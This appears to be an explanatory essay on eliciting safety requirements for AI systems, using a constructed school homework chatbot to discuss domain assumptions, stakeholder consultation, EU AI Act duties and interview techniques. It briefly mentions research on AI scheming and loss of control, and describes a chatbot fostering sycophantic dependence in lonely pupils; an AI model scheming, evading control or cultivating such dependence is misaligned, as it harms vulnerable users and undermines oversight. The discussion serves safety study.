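# Eliciting safety requirements for AI systems when it is unclear how they will fail

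## What is a safety requirement, and why can stakeholders not simply state it?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software and systems engineering that works out what a system is for and records it precisely enough for others to build and check the system. If the system can hurt people, this work includes finding its safety requirements. A safety requirement is a condition in the world that must hold to keep people from harm, for example that no passenger ever steps into an empty lift shaft. Engineers seldom know all such conditions themselves, so they have to learn them from stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by the system. Drawing out what stakeholders know, need and fear is called elicitation. *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews* (Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi, 2012) describes elicitation as learning, surfacing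 and discovering requirements, which implies that stakeholders do not arrive with a finished list.

Harm is damage, physical or not, to a person, group or society. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to an outcome a stakeholder will not accept. A failure mode is a particular way in which a component or process can go wrong. For example, a worn sensor may signal that lift doors are shut when they are open, which is a failure mode. The open doors above an empty shaft are the hazard, even when nobody is near them, and the injury to someone who falls is the harm. Hazards can also exist when nothing has broken.

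Safety is rarely absolute. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and adds that one must ask to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. An engineer can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, but needs the people concerned to help judge whether they should have to live with that risk.

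### The requirement, the specification and the world between them

In the 1990s the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a requirement relates to the machine that is supposed to meet it. Their framework appeared in 1997 in a paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In Zave's own summary, the paper shows that for requirements the environment, meaning the part of the world around the machine, is not the most important thing but the only thing. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a short glossary drawn from the paper, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to become true in the world because of the machine. A domain assumption, D, is a claim about the world that holds whatever the machine does. A specification, S, is a statement of what the machine itself must do, in a form that programmers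 can implement directly. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the framework to machine learning, writes the relation between them as

D, S ⊨ R

If the world is as D describes and the machine behaves as S describes, then R holds. The symbol stands for entailment, and Jackson (1997) insists in *The meaning of requirements* that R must follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the world. So if D and S entail R, and the machine met S but R still failed, something in D was false.

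Jackson uses a lift as an example. Passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the control software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches short of the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after its motor stops. Both facts are needed to show that the rule "switch off the motor when the sensor comes on" brings the car to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor.

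The same relation looks less comfortable when people take the place of the lift shaft. Consider a constructed example. A secondary school gives its pupils a homework chatbot, which a vendor has built on a general-purpose language model. Pupils use it for essays and equations. Many of the teenagers also use it for company, mostly in the evening, and talk to it about friends, sleep, food and how they feel. The school and the vendor have agreed on three statements:

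- R: no pupil acts on dangerous health advice.
- S: the chatbot refers health questions to the school nurse.
- D: a nurse is available, and pupils go to her.

A sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot at eleven at night how long she can go without eating before a competition. The chatbot gives no advice and refers her to the school nurse. The nurse works three mornings a week, and the girl does not want her classmates to see her waiting outside the door, so she follows a stranger's fasting plan from a forum instead. The chatbot meets its specification (S) in full, and a tester who checked its replies against S would pass it. The requirement (R) still fails because the assumption about the domain (D) is false.

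Even if D was true when the school wrote it down, the new system may make it false. Jackson points out that a new system almost always changes its environment, so D has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running. He adds that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, pupils who used to knock on the nurse's door may stop once they can talk to the system at home.

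S also has the weakness that it uses the term "health question". In Jackson's strict sense, a specification may refer only to events that the machine and the world share, which here means the text a pupil types. "Health question" is a category in the minds of teachers and nurses, and it is unclear whether a request for a 1,000-calorie meal plan for the swimming team is a health question or cookery homework. Jackson describes the same problem in an airline system, where "flight" seems a natural term to build on until someone asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight.

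*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, turns the relation into four checks: whether the program satisfies S, whether S and D together ensure R, whether the team has found all the relevant requirements, and whether it has found all the relevant domain assumptions. Engineers can settle the first with enough information about the program, and the second by reasoning. The last two depend on what people outside the team know. In Easterbrook's example, the same password lock software works well in an office but fails in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

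### Why nobody can dictate the list

In the school, the nurse knows her hours, the pupils know whether they would go to her, and the vendor's engineers know how reliably the chatbot recognises a question about fasting. No one person knows all of R, S and D, and people leave things out even when they describe the part they know.

One cause is that people like solving problems. Easterbrook observes that stakeholders, when asked what they need, often answer with their idea of how the system should work. A head teacher who says "it should send them to the nurse" has offered S without stating the fear behind it or the assumption that the nurse is there. Familiarity with the field is another cause, and it also affects the people asking the questions. According to Niknafs and Berry's *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, an analyst who knows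 a field in depth understands the problem more easily but can fall for tacit assumptions and overlook obvious issues. But *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) notes that stakeholders without a solid grasp of the domain may struggle to state their requirements precisely.

In *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues sort these gaps by who is missing what. A "known unknown" is something the requirements engineer knows and the stakeholder does not. An "unknown known" is something the stakeholder knows but has not told the engineer. An "unknown unknown" is something neither of them is aware of. The pupils' embarrassment about the nurse's door is an unknown known, because any of them could report it but nobody at the vendor has thought to ask. A good interview may bring it out. Questions alone work poorly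 for unknown unknowns, and Ahmad and colleagues hold that AI projects have many, because some of what a system does becomes known only after its developers train the model on data.

### Three ways in which a failure can be unclear

People may see the same effect and disagree about whether it is a harm. One pupil talks to the chatbot for an hour every night and calls it the best part of her day. Her father calls it dependence, and the vendor's product manager calls it engagement. They disagree about how a sixteen-year-old should spend her evenings, and more usage data would not settle that, so somebody has to negotiate or decide.

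In a case study by Ahmad and colleagues, an app reminds people with type 2 diabetes to stand up. It could remind someone who was already standing, or fail to remind someone who had sat too long. A missed reminder might set back the patient's clinical goals, but the project manager judged that needless reminders were worse for users because they irritate people, and minimizing them became the aim. The study's three participants were all members of the app's team, so patients had no chance in the study to say which error they minded more.

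In other cases everyone would agree that the effect is a harm, but nobody has seen it yet. Suppose that pupils who confide in the chatbot from the age of eleven are slower at sixteen to tell an adult when they are in danger. Parents, teachers and the vendor would all want to prevent that, but the chatbot has been running for only one term, so asking them what has gone wrong so far would not reveal it. Stakeholders would have to imagine the effect, or the school would have to watch for it.

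Stakeholders find it hardest to describe an effect that arises only when several conditions combine. The chatbot's warm manner is pleasant, the referral rule is prudent, and a nurse's room that closes at weekends is normal. But on a Friday night, a pupil who by now confides only in the chatbot could tell it that she has taken too many tablets, and it would refer her to a nurse who is away until Monday. No component would have failed, and each stakeholder could have described one of the conditions correctly and without alarm. Analysts use causal maps (diagrams of what people believe causes what) and a hazard analysis called STPA largely because of combinations like this one.

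### What AI adds to the difficulty

These problems can also occur with ordinary software, but Habli names two properties of current AI that make them worse. The first is under-specificity, the gap between what people intend when they deploy a system and the tangible specification developers use to build it. The second is opacity. If nobody can explain how a model arrives at its output, it is hard to trace a harm to its cause or predict the next one.

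The gap is wider for general-purpose models, because their developers often deliberately avoid giving them a defined purpose. The school wanted homework help. No one wrote a specification for keeping teenagers company, so no one wrote down what would count as doing it badly. *Specifications* (2024) divides the missing material into a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which describes how to verify that the result does so. Traditional software has a requirements document for the first and tests with known inputs and outputs for the second. An instruction to "be supportive" doesn't give a tester either one. Habli considers hazard analysis feasible, though challenging, for an AI system with one narrow purpose. He thinks it is far more complex for general-purpose models, partly because organisations that deploy a model often lack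 the access to it and its data that they would need to judge the likelihood of harm, which is also true of the school.

The machine's side of the relation has also changed. Jackson could treat the computer as a formal system whose manual defines exactly what each instruction does, so all the untidiness lay in the world outside. A language model interprets free text and responds probabilistically, so S now holds most of the time at best. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) argues that developers can no longer rely on internal correctness to ensure the outcome.

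Improving S alone can leave most of the failures in place. In an invented example, pupils ask 1,000 health questions in a year, the chatbot refers 99 per cent of them, and pupils follow three referrals in ten. The chatbot then fails to refer ten questions, and pupils ignore 693 referrals. A better model that refers 99.9 per cent cuts the ten to one, but pupils still ignore about 699 referrals. It is tempting to spend all the effort on S because the vendor can measure and reduce missed referrals, whereas ignored referrals depend on D, which only the pupils and the nurse know much about.

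### Which harms count as safety?

A chatbot that keeps people company can also do kinds of damage that safety engineers did not traditionally study. According to Habli, harm in system safety primarily meant injury to people, then damage to property; psychological health and the environment were added recently. Discussion of AI safety has added discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone what psychologists call "concept creep", meaning that it has come to cover both milder cases of the same thing and things of a new kind.

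The case for restraint is mainly practical. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, asked whether the safety-critical community could realistically take on intangible harms. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, would add psychological harm, partly because of the evidence about social media and the regulation that followed. They would leave out systemic harms, because these pose intractable practical problems for current safety methods. The school example suggests why. An analyst can reconstruct how one pupil came to stop eating. But when a gap slowly widens between pupils who learn with the chatbot and pupils who let it do the work, there is no single moment when the harm occurs and no agreed point at which the gap becomes unacceptable.

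Those who favour the wide scope start with the harms and consider methods later. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, propose to define safety by the harms that different AI systems may cause. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness in AI and AI safety, calls for attention to climate change, warfare, policing and the algorithms that decide who qualifies for benefits. It acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw, citing the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) adds that many research projects aim to prevent harm from AI without using engineering methods, and that defining the field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude them.

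Some of the disagreement is about causes, and safety engineers often take the broader view of these. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the system safety pioneer Nancy Leveson, who defines her discipline as the management of hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. That work covers organisations and human factors as well as code, so even a few kinds of harm can have a great many causes.

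The wide list of harms is the better starting point for elicitation, even for a team that cares only about physical injury. In the Friday night example, the pupil's attachment to the chatbot is one of the causes of the physical danger, and an interviewer who had ruled out emotional dependence would not have heard about it. Habli similarly keeps physical and psychological harm at the core, but wants moral, political and social harms considered systematically and, where they are causally relevant, included in safety work. The objection of Fearnley and colleagues matters more later, when someone must state how much of a systemic harm is tolerable and how to check it.

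### How far research has got

Several mapping studies, which collect and classify a field's publications, cover requirements engineering for AI. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) found 43 studies up to mid-2021. Thirty included some empirical work, mostly on self-driving vehicles or data requirements, with little on ethics, trust and explainability. It concluded that existing practices did not adapt well enough to AI.

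*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to July 2023 and found 126 studies. Of these, 87 covered elicitation, and interviews were the most common established technique. Only four studies offered tools. Of the 126 studies, 74 proposed a solution and 25 validated one, but 20 of those 25 validated their own proposals. Another 22 of the proposals came with some evaluation in practice, but independent tests are scarce. The most frequent challenges were specifying requirements, explainability, and the gap between machine-learning engineers and end users.

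*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) still cites this mapping and an older one of machine-learning systems as covering the scope of the field. The newer one stops in July 2023, so it can cover little about chatbots like the school's. Related research on software quality looks no more mature. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (2026) found that the work on quality models was largely conceptual, and only 2 of its 33 studies contributed a tool for assessing a system.

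## Who should be asked, who must be asked by law, and who is asked in practice?

A team has to decide whom to ask before deciding how to ask them. In the school example, the vendor's product manager would probably think first of the head teacher, who signs the contract, and then of the pupils, who use the chatbot. That list leaves out the nurse, although the referral rule depends on her.

Designers commonly distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) describes algorithms that help child welfare agencies decide where to place children and predict risks to them. The caseworkers who consult such a tool are direct stakeholders, and foster children and foster families are indirect ones. Mihalcea and colleagues argue that if developers fail to involve these groups,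 the tool's decisions can endanger the children and drive caseworkers out of their jobs.

Indirect stakeholders are easy to overlook because they do not appear in usage data. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* mentions speech-to-text tools that wrote made-up treatments into medical records. The doctor is the user, and the patient may never learn that software wrote the record. At the school, a pupil might tell the chatbot that a friend is cutting herself. The friend has never used the chatbot, but she has a great deal at stake in its answer.

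A team can search for stakeholders in several ways, and each turns up different people. It can search by role, asking at each stage of the system's life who pays for it, supplies the model, installs the system, uses it, supervises it, handles complaints and deals with the consequences when it fails. For the school, the team would find the company that trained the language model and the hospital that receives a pupil on a Friday night. The team can also search by exposure, starting from a feared harm and asking who would suffer it most and who could least easily avoid it. This way, it would find the swimming team, whose members have a particular reason to ask about fasting.

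In a search by power, a team looks for people who could change the system or the world around it. The vendor can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, the model's developer can retrain the model, and the head teacher can pay for more of the nurse's time. People with power tend to be in the meetings already, but the team has to go out and find people with high exposure and little power, such as an eleven-year-old who has few friends.

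Finally, the team can ask each person who else to ask, which social researchers call snowball sampling. The nurse may name a sports coach who has noticed that some girls skip lunch, and the coach may name a former pupil. The team stops when the interviews produce no new names. Because each person names people they know, this method misses isolated people, who may use a chatbot for company the most. Starting several chains from people who do not know each other helps a little.

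None of these searches has a natural end. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) observes that it is rarely feasible to engage everyone a system affects, and lists the choice of whom to involve among the field's open questions. It adds that nobody can list the people a general-purpose model will affect while its uses are unclear.

### What each group can see

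The groups are in a position to notice different things. The table shows tendencies, and one person may belong to several groups. For example, a pupil is both a user and a member of an affected group.

| Group | Tends to know | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | What the system can do, how it fails in tests, what is cheap to change | How people live around it, and uses that nobody planned |
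| Users | What they really do with it, and how they get round its limits | Errors they cannot recognise, slow changes in themselves, effects on others |
| Regulators | The law, past accidents, patterns across many products | The details of one site, and new uses that have not yet led to complaints |
| Affected groups | What a harm costs them, and which safeguards they would avoid | Which part of the system caused it, and whether others suffer the same |

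Developers can have blind spots even when they care about safety. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, developers who build on open models report that new uses and risks appear too fast for them to keep their safeguards current. The lack of standard safety tools also makes each safeguard slower and more expensive to install. Such a team may know it is missing something but have no time to find out what.

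### What European law requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and evaluate the risks that may arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The article does not name anybody whom the provider has to ask.

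The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. People have confided in chatbots for years, so under this definition a provider that sold one for homework could not ignore teenagers confiding in it late at night.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, explains foreseeability more fully. Its preamble discusses a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards without significant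 technical modification, and must correct observed or reported misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

This explanation is about the ban, not Article 9, so it is only a guide to how European lawmakers use the phrase. It suggests that a provider need not imagine every possible harm but cannot wait until someone has suffered one. What is foreseeable also depends on who is making the prediction. Pupils could predict that few of them would go to the nurse, but the vendor's engineers might not. A court deciding what a reasonable provider would have foreseen might ask whether such a provider would have spoken to a pupil, which the text of Article 9 does not settle.

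Article 27 requires certain deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. In the assessment, they must state which categories of people the system is likely to affect, what specific harms those people risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if those harms occur.

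A deployer therefore has to name the affected groups but does not have to speak to them. The Act's preamble, which explains the law but creates no duties of its own, suggests that deployers could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Kallina and colleagues quote another passage, about promoting "stakeholders' participation" in design, from the Act's tenth chapter, which covers voluntary codes of conduct. European data protection law goes slightly further. When processing is likely to put people at high risk, an organisation must, "where appropriate", seek the views of those whose data it uses.

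### Postponed dates and uncovered systems

Few of the high-risk duties are binding yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed most of them. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official legal database, lists the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force. The National Law Review reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

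According to the preamble by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain uses in education, employment and credit. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices. Articles 9 and 27 are both in the postponed part of the Act. The lawmakers say they postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which would have raised the cost of compliance.

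Older systems may avoid the new duties for longer. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This rule is harder to apply to a chatbot whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months than to a machine with a serial number, and the preamble does not specify when such a replacement becomes a significant change.

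These articles may never apply to the school's chatbot. Annex III covers education systems by their intended purpose, such as deciding admissions or evaluating what pupils have learned. A program that only helps with homework probably falls outside it. Pupils' evening conversations with the program for company would not change that, even though they are the source of danger in this example. If the vendor added a feature that marked essays, the product could become high-risk, and a state school would then have to assess its impact before using it.

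Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, and the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help them comply. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, those that may pose systemic risks, meaning risks with large effects across the EU. Companies that sign commit to searching for such risks in a structured way and writing scenarios of how they might arise. They must always assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Emotional dependence among teenagers is not one of the four, so companies would have to assess it only if their search identified it as a systemic risk. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". Following one does not create a legal presumption that a company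 has complied, although companies may rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary and covers governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It is more explicit about consultation than Articles 9 and 27, recommending that organisations collect and use feedback about possible harms from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. An American school could make this a requirement in its contract with a vendor. Otherwise, the vendor faces no penalty for ignoring the recommendation.

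### Whom companies ask

The law leaves consultation largely to companies, so their habits matter. Kallina and colleagues compared those habits with the advice in 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. They left out guidance written by companies. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power, 26 to understand a system's social setting, and 22 to anticipate risks.

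They then surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI systems, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Most questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, which made it harder to describe good intentions instead of actual practice. They also interviewed ten of the respondents for about an hour each.

Fifty-eight per cent had involved stakeholders to understand their needs, 48 per cent to make the system easier to use, and 41 per cent to better meet customers' expectations. Only 11 per cent had done so to give the people affected a say. Legal requirements motivated 28 per cent, who ranked them as their second most important reason, so the law seems to matter to people who think it applies.

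The choice of stakeholders followed the same pattern. Typical end-users took part in 58 per cent of cases and outside domain experts in 23 per cent. Of the respondents, 32 per cent thought their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent had involved any such people. Similarly, 28 per cent thought their system affected the general public, and 4 per cent had involved members of the public.

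Timing may matter even more for safety. The most common methods were prototype tests (42 per cent) and usability tests (41 per cent), and eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late. No interviewee described setting a system's objectives with its users or other people affected. A pupil in a usability test can say that the referral message is confusing, but by then nobody is asking her whether the chatbot should talk about food at all, or whether anyone goes to the nurse. In the requirements framework, such a test collects comments on the specification after others have settled the requirement and the domain assumptions.

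Some developers find out about harms but fail to get them addressed. Eight interviewees said that what stakeholders told them could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven saw possible conflicts with what managers or colleagues already believed. One interviewee, who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

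The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and the survey's title probably attracted people who already cared about involving stakeholders, so Kallina and colleagues reasonably infer that practice elsewhere may be worse. They also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when the teams expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This result is weaker evidence than the low percentages, because 4 per cent of 130 is only about five people, and with so few cases of public involvement the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

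### Whose harms safety research names

A team with little access to affected people might turn to published research for a list of harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines what such a team would find. It covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

Language models coded the papers from their titles and abstracts alone. A first model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and kept doubtful cases as safety or ethics. That left 8,374 papers. A second model, with longer instructions and worked examples, scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper and discarded those where it was minor, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. For each of these, the model recorded the methods, the kinds of evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned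 any harm that AI causes to people or social groups. To code race, it had to copy out the relevant phrase before classifying it.

About 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mentioned such a harm, against 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Ninety-four per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. About 1 per cent used data from participants, compared with about 10 per cent of ethics papers, and 0.8 per cent drew on deployed systems, compared with about 5 per cent in ethics.

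Silva checked the coding by running a model from another company on samples of the papers. The two models agreed closely on whether an abstract named Black communities, with a kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed fairly well on whether it mentioned social harm (0.70), and less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to count (0.46). One of the two authors read the cases in which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's labels in 96 of 131. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes they shared would remain.

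The definitions explain part of the contrast. The study defines ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A paper on racial bias in a language model is normally classed as ethics. Catastrophic risk does not count as a social harm on its own, so a paper about preventing a pandemic could score zero. Silva acknowledges the problem and presents three measures as independent of the labels, but one of them, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers meet the definition of safety.

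The other two are better supported. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, regardless of how the model had classified them, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety, and 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers. So a developer who reads only papers from the large machine-learning conferences will see little of this work, whatever it is called.

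Abstracts show only what researchers choose to put forward. They don't show what else is in the paper, whom the researchers consulted, or whether a method protects people the abstract doesn't mention. A better defence against fasting advice would help the girl on the swimming team even if the abstract mentioned only "harmful outputs". But safeguards can also cause harm. Several of the ethics papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models safer, disadvantaged people who speak African American English. A developer who measured only how much abuse a filter caught would not learn that it also silenced some users.

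Catastrophic risk, like race, gets little attention in this research. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about scheming by AI systems, controlling them, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. A team that took its list of hazards from these abstracts would find a lot about interpreting and attacking models, but relatively little about discrimination or catastrophe.

### The case for asking more people

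The gaps in the table above support the argument from knowledge, because the people a domain assumption describes are often the easiest source of the truth about it. Kallina and colleagues cite research in which a poor fit with clinicians' needs and working processes caused most of the problems when hospitals introduced machine-learning systems. But the direct evidence that participation finds more harms is more limited than the guidance implies. Mihalcea and colleagues assert that participatory approaches help anticipate harms early, but they cite no comparison. A proper test would compare what outsiders and insiders find in the same system, which is why work such as a study of Dutch welfare matters.

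The argument from legitimacy does not depend on that result. People who would bear a risk have a claim to help decide whether it is acceptable, so a vendor should still ask pupils even if it could predict their answers perfectly. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) make both arguments in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, treating participation as a source of information for developers and as a matter of fairness to citizens.

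Involving outsiders can also counter a company's own interests. The manager who worried about bad press already had the information from an employee. Parents and patient groups have no sales targets and can keep raising a harm that the company would prefer to drop. But outsiders have their own interests too. Parents may want more surveillance than is good for their children, and teachers may want a system that saves them work. Asking several groups makes it harder to mistake one group's interests for the general good.

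### Objections and replies

Jauhar and colleagues warn that participation can be merely "a box checked for compliance", and that powerful actors can use participants to lend legitimacy to decisions already made. The late usability tests in the survey give this worry some support. The most useful safeguard is to ask people before the team fixes the system's purpose. If the team also publishes what people said and what changed as a result, outsiders can judge whether the consultation was real. Kallina and colleagues propose that the law require an impact assessment at the very start, including a report on how the developer agreed the system's objective with affected communities. That would help, but a company could still treat the assessment as a formality, and the report would have little effect unless a regulator read it.

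Participation is also a burden on participants, who give unpaid time, often when they have little of it, and may have to describe the worst things that have happened to them. Jauhar and colleagues add that people need to understand how AI systems work and what risks they pose to participate meaningfully, and that many people in India, where digital literacy is limited, do not. Much of this burden comes from asking the wrong questions. A pupil can say whom she would tell about a friend's eating without knowing how a language model works. A team can also pay people for their time and read the nurse's existing records before it interviews anyone. Simulated answers from a language model playing the pupil are weak evidence about what happens in a real school, even though they would spare real pupils the burden.

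The people who come forward may not represent the rest. Jauhar and colleagues report that consultations on AI governance in India have drawn mainly on industry representatives, officials, and a limited part of civil society, mostly legal researchers and technology academics. At the school, the pupils' council would probably consist of confident, popular teenagers. Broad labels can make this problem hard to see. Of the 254 papers on race that Silva studied, 137 referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities", without saying which.

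How much this matters depends on what the answers are for. If a team is looking for hazards, one unrepresentative pupil who says that nobody goes to the nurse's door is enough to put the assumption in doubt, and the team can then count how many others agree. At that stage, the range of people asked matters more than their proportions. If the team is deciding how much risk pupils should bear, an unrepresentative group can do damage, because its preferences will stand in for everyone's. A recent change to the AI Act illustrates this. The Act had required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union reduced this to a duty to take supportive measures, citing "experience shared by stakeholders" and the burden on smaller firms. The preamble does not say whether those stakeholders included the staff or anyone affected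 by their work.

Participants usually have no power over the result, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Nearly half of the interviewees in the company study said the main difficulty was getting colleagues to act on what stakeholders had told them. Kallina and colleagues also cite a review of 80 research articles on software built with outside participants. In most of them, the participants had no influence over the core objectives. People who describe a danger and then see the system go ahead unchanged have reason to refuse to take part again.

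Other fields have given participants real power. Jauhar and colleagues describe an Indian law of 2013 under which 80 per cent of affected families must consent before the state acquires land for a private company's public-purpose project. Officials can count these families because the land has a boundary on a map. They could not count everyone whom a language model with millions of users might affect, and giving each of those people a veto would stop safe systems along with dangerous ones. Full involvement would also weaken security. If the vendor explained to every pupil how the chatbot recognises a question about fasting, some would use the explanation to avoid detection.

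The boundary is clear enough for a single school. The school could let pupils and parents vote on whether the chatbot talks about health at all, and leave the details of the filter to the vendor and the nurse. It could also require the vendor to respond in writing to every danger that a pupil or parent raises, including those the vendor decides not to act on. This would give pupils and parents much less power than a veto, but it would create a record that the vendor knew about each danger.

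## How can people be helped to describe harms they have not yet met?

"What could go wrong?" is a hard question for a pupil to answer about a school chatbot she uses every evening. She has no list of hazards in mind, and will probably begin with what she likes about it. Interviewers and workshop leaders therefore ask easier questions, such as what happened the last time she could not sleep, or what a newspaper might report if the chatbot failed.

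Running more tests on a model does not remove the need to ask people about harms they have not yet met. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. It found that 170 test only for risks that somebody has already described, and two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

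Which technique to use depends on whether people dispute the harm, have not seen it yet, or would meet it only when several conditions combine.

### Asking why until there is something to record

An interviewer looking for harms should prepare a few opening questions and then follow up freely. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which reviews techniques from safety-critical industries, lists this semi-structured format alongside fully scripted and fully open interviews. A good follow-up is to ask why something matters, then why that answer matters, until the person describes an event or names something they care about for its own sake.

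In an invented interview, a sixteen-year-old says of the chatbot that "it is always there", which a product manager might record as praise. The interviewer asks why that matters, and she says that some nights she lies awake worrying while her friends are asleep. When asked what she did on such nights last year, she says she used to ring her older sister, but hasn't since January because her sister asks a lot of questions and the chatbot doesn't make a fuss. The interviewer then asks who would find out if something were badly wrong at two in the morning. She thinks for a while and says that probably nobody would.

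The interviewer can now fill in a record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | A pupil is awake and worried at night, and the chatbot answers at once, every time |
| Effect | She stops ringing the sister she used to confide in, so nobody learns how she is |
| Who bears it | The pupil, and the sister, who no longer hears from her |
| Evidence | One pupil's account of the months since January, which her call history could confirm |
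| Confidence | High that the calls stopped; low that the chatbot caused it, because the sister also started a new job in January |
| Who disagrees | The pupil, who is glad that nobody questions her; the product manager, who sees a popular feature |

The condition and the effect contain only things that somebody could check. They leave out the word "dependence" because the pupil would reject her father's insistence on it. Their disagreement belongs in the last field, where the team can return to it while keeping it separate from the facts.

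The entries also have to be specific. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran workshops about an emotional support chatbot and told participants that "mental health" was too vague a risk for a developer to act on, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough. Once several entries share a condition or an effect, an analyst can join them into a causal map.

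People who feel pressed for a reason often give one whether or not it is true, so the interviewer should keep returning to events. Asking why works well for disputed harms and for what Ahmad and colleagues call unknown knowns, but the pupil can report only her own part. If she does not know that the nurse is away until Monday, she cannot warn anyone about it.

### Near misses and invented cases

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by chance did not. The interviewer asks what happened, what stopped it from getting worse, and whether the same thing would stop it next time. Suppose a pupil was telling the chatbot about pills late one Friday when her mother came in to look for a phone charger. Nearly all the conditions for a disaster were present, and only luck prevented it. Near misses are therefore some of the best evidence about harms that occur only when several conditions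 combine.

People will have noticed few near misses from a chatbot that has run for one term, so the team may have to use examples from other systems. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database record harms and near harms from systems already in use. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) study how to judge whether an old incident is relevant to a new product, which depends on the conditions the two share. Their software compares a product with 2,034 recorded incidents. At first it compared them by how similar their descriptions were and by eight features, such as the type of technology, the setting and the main users.

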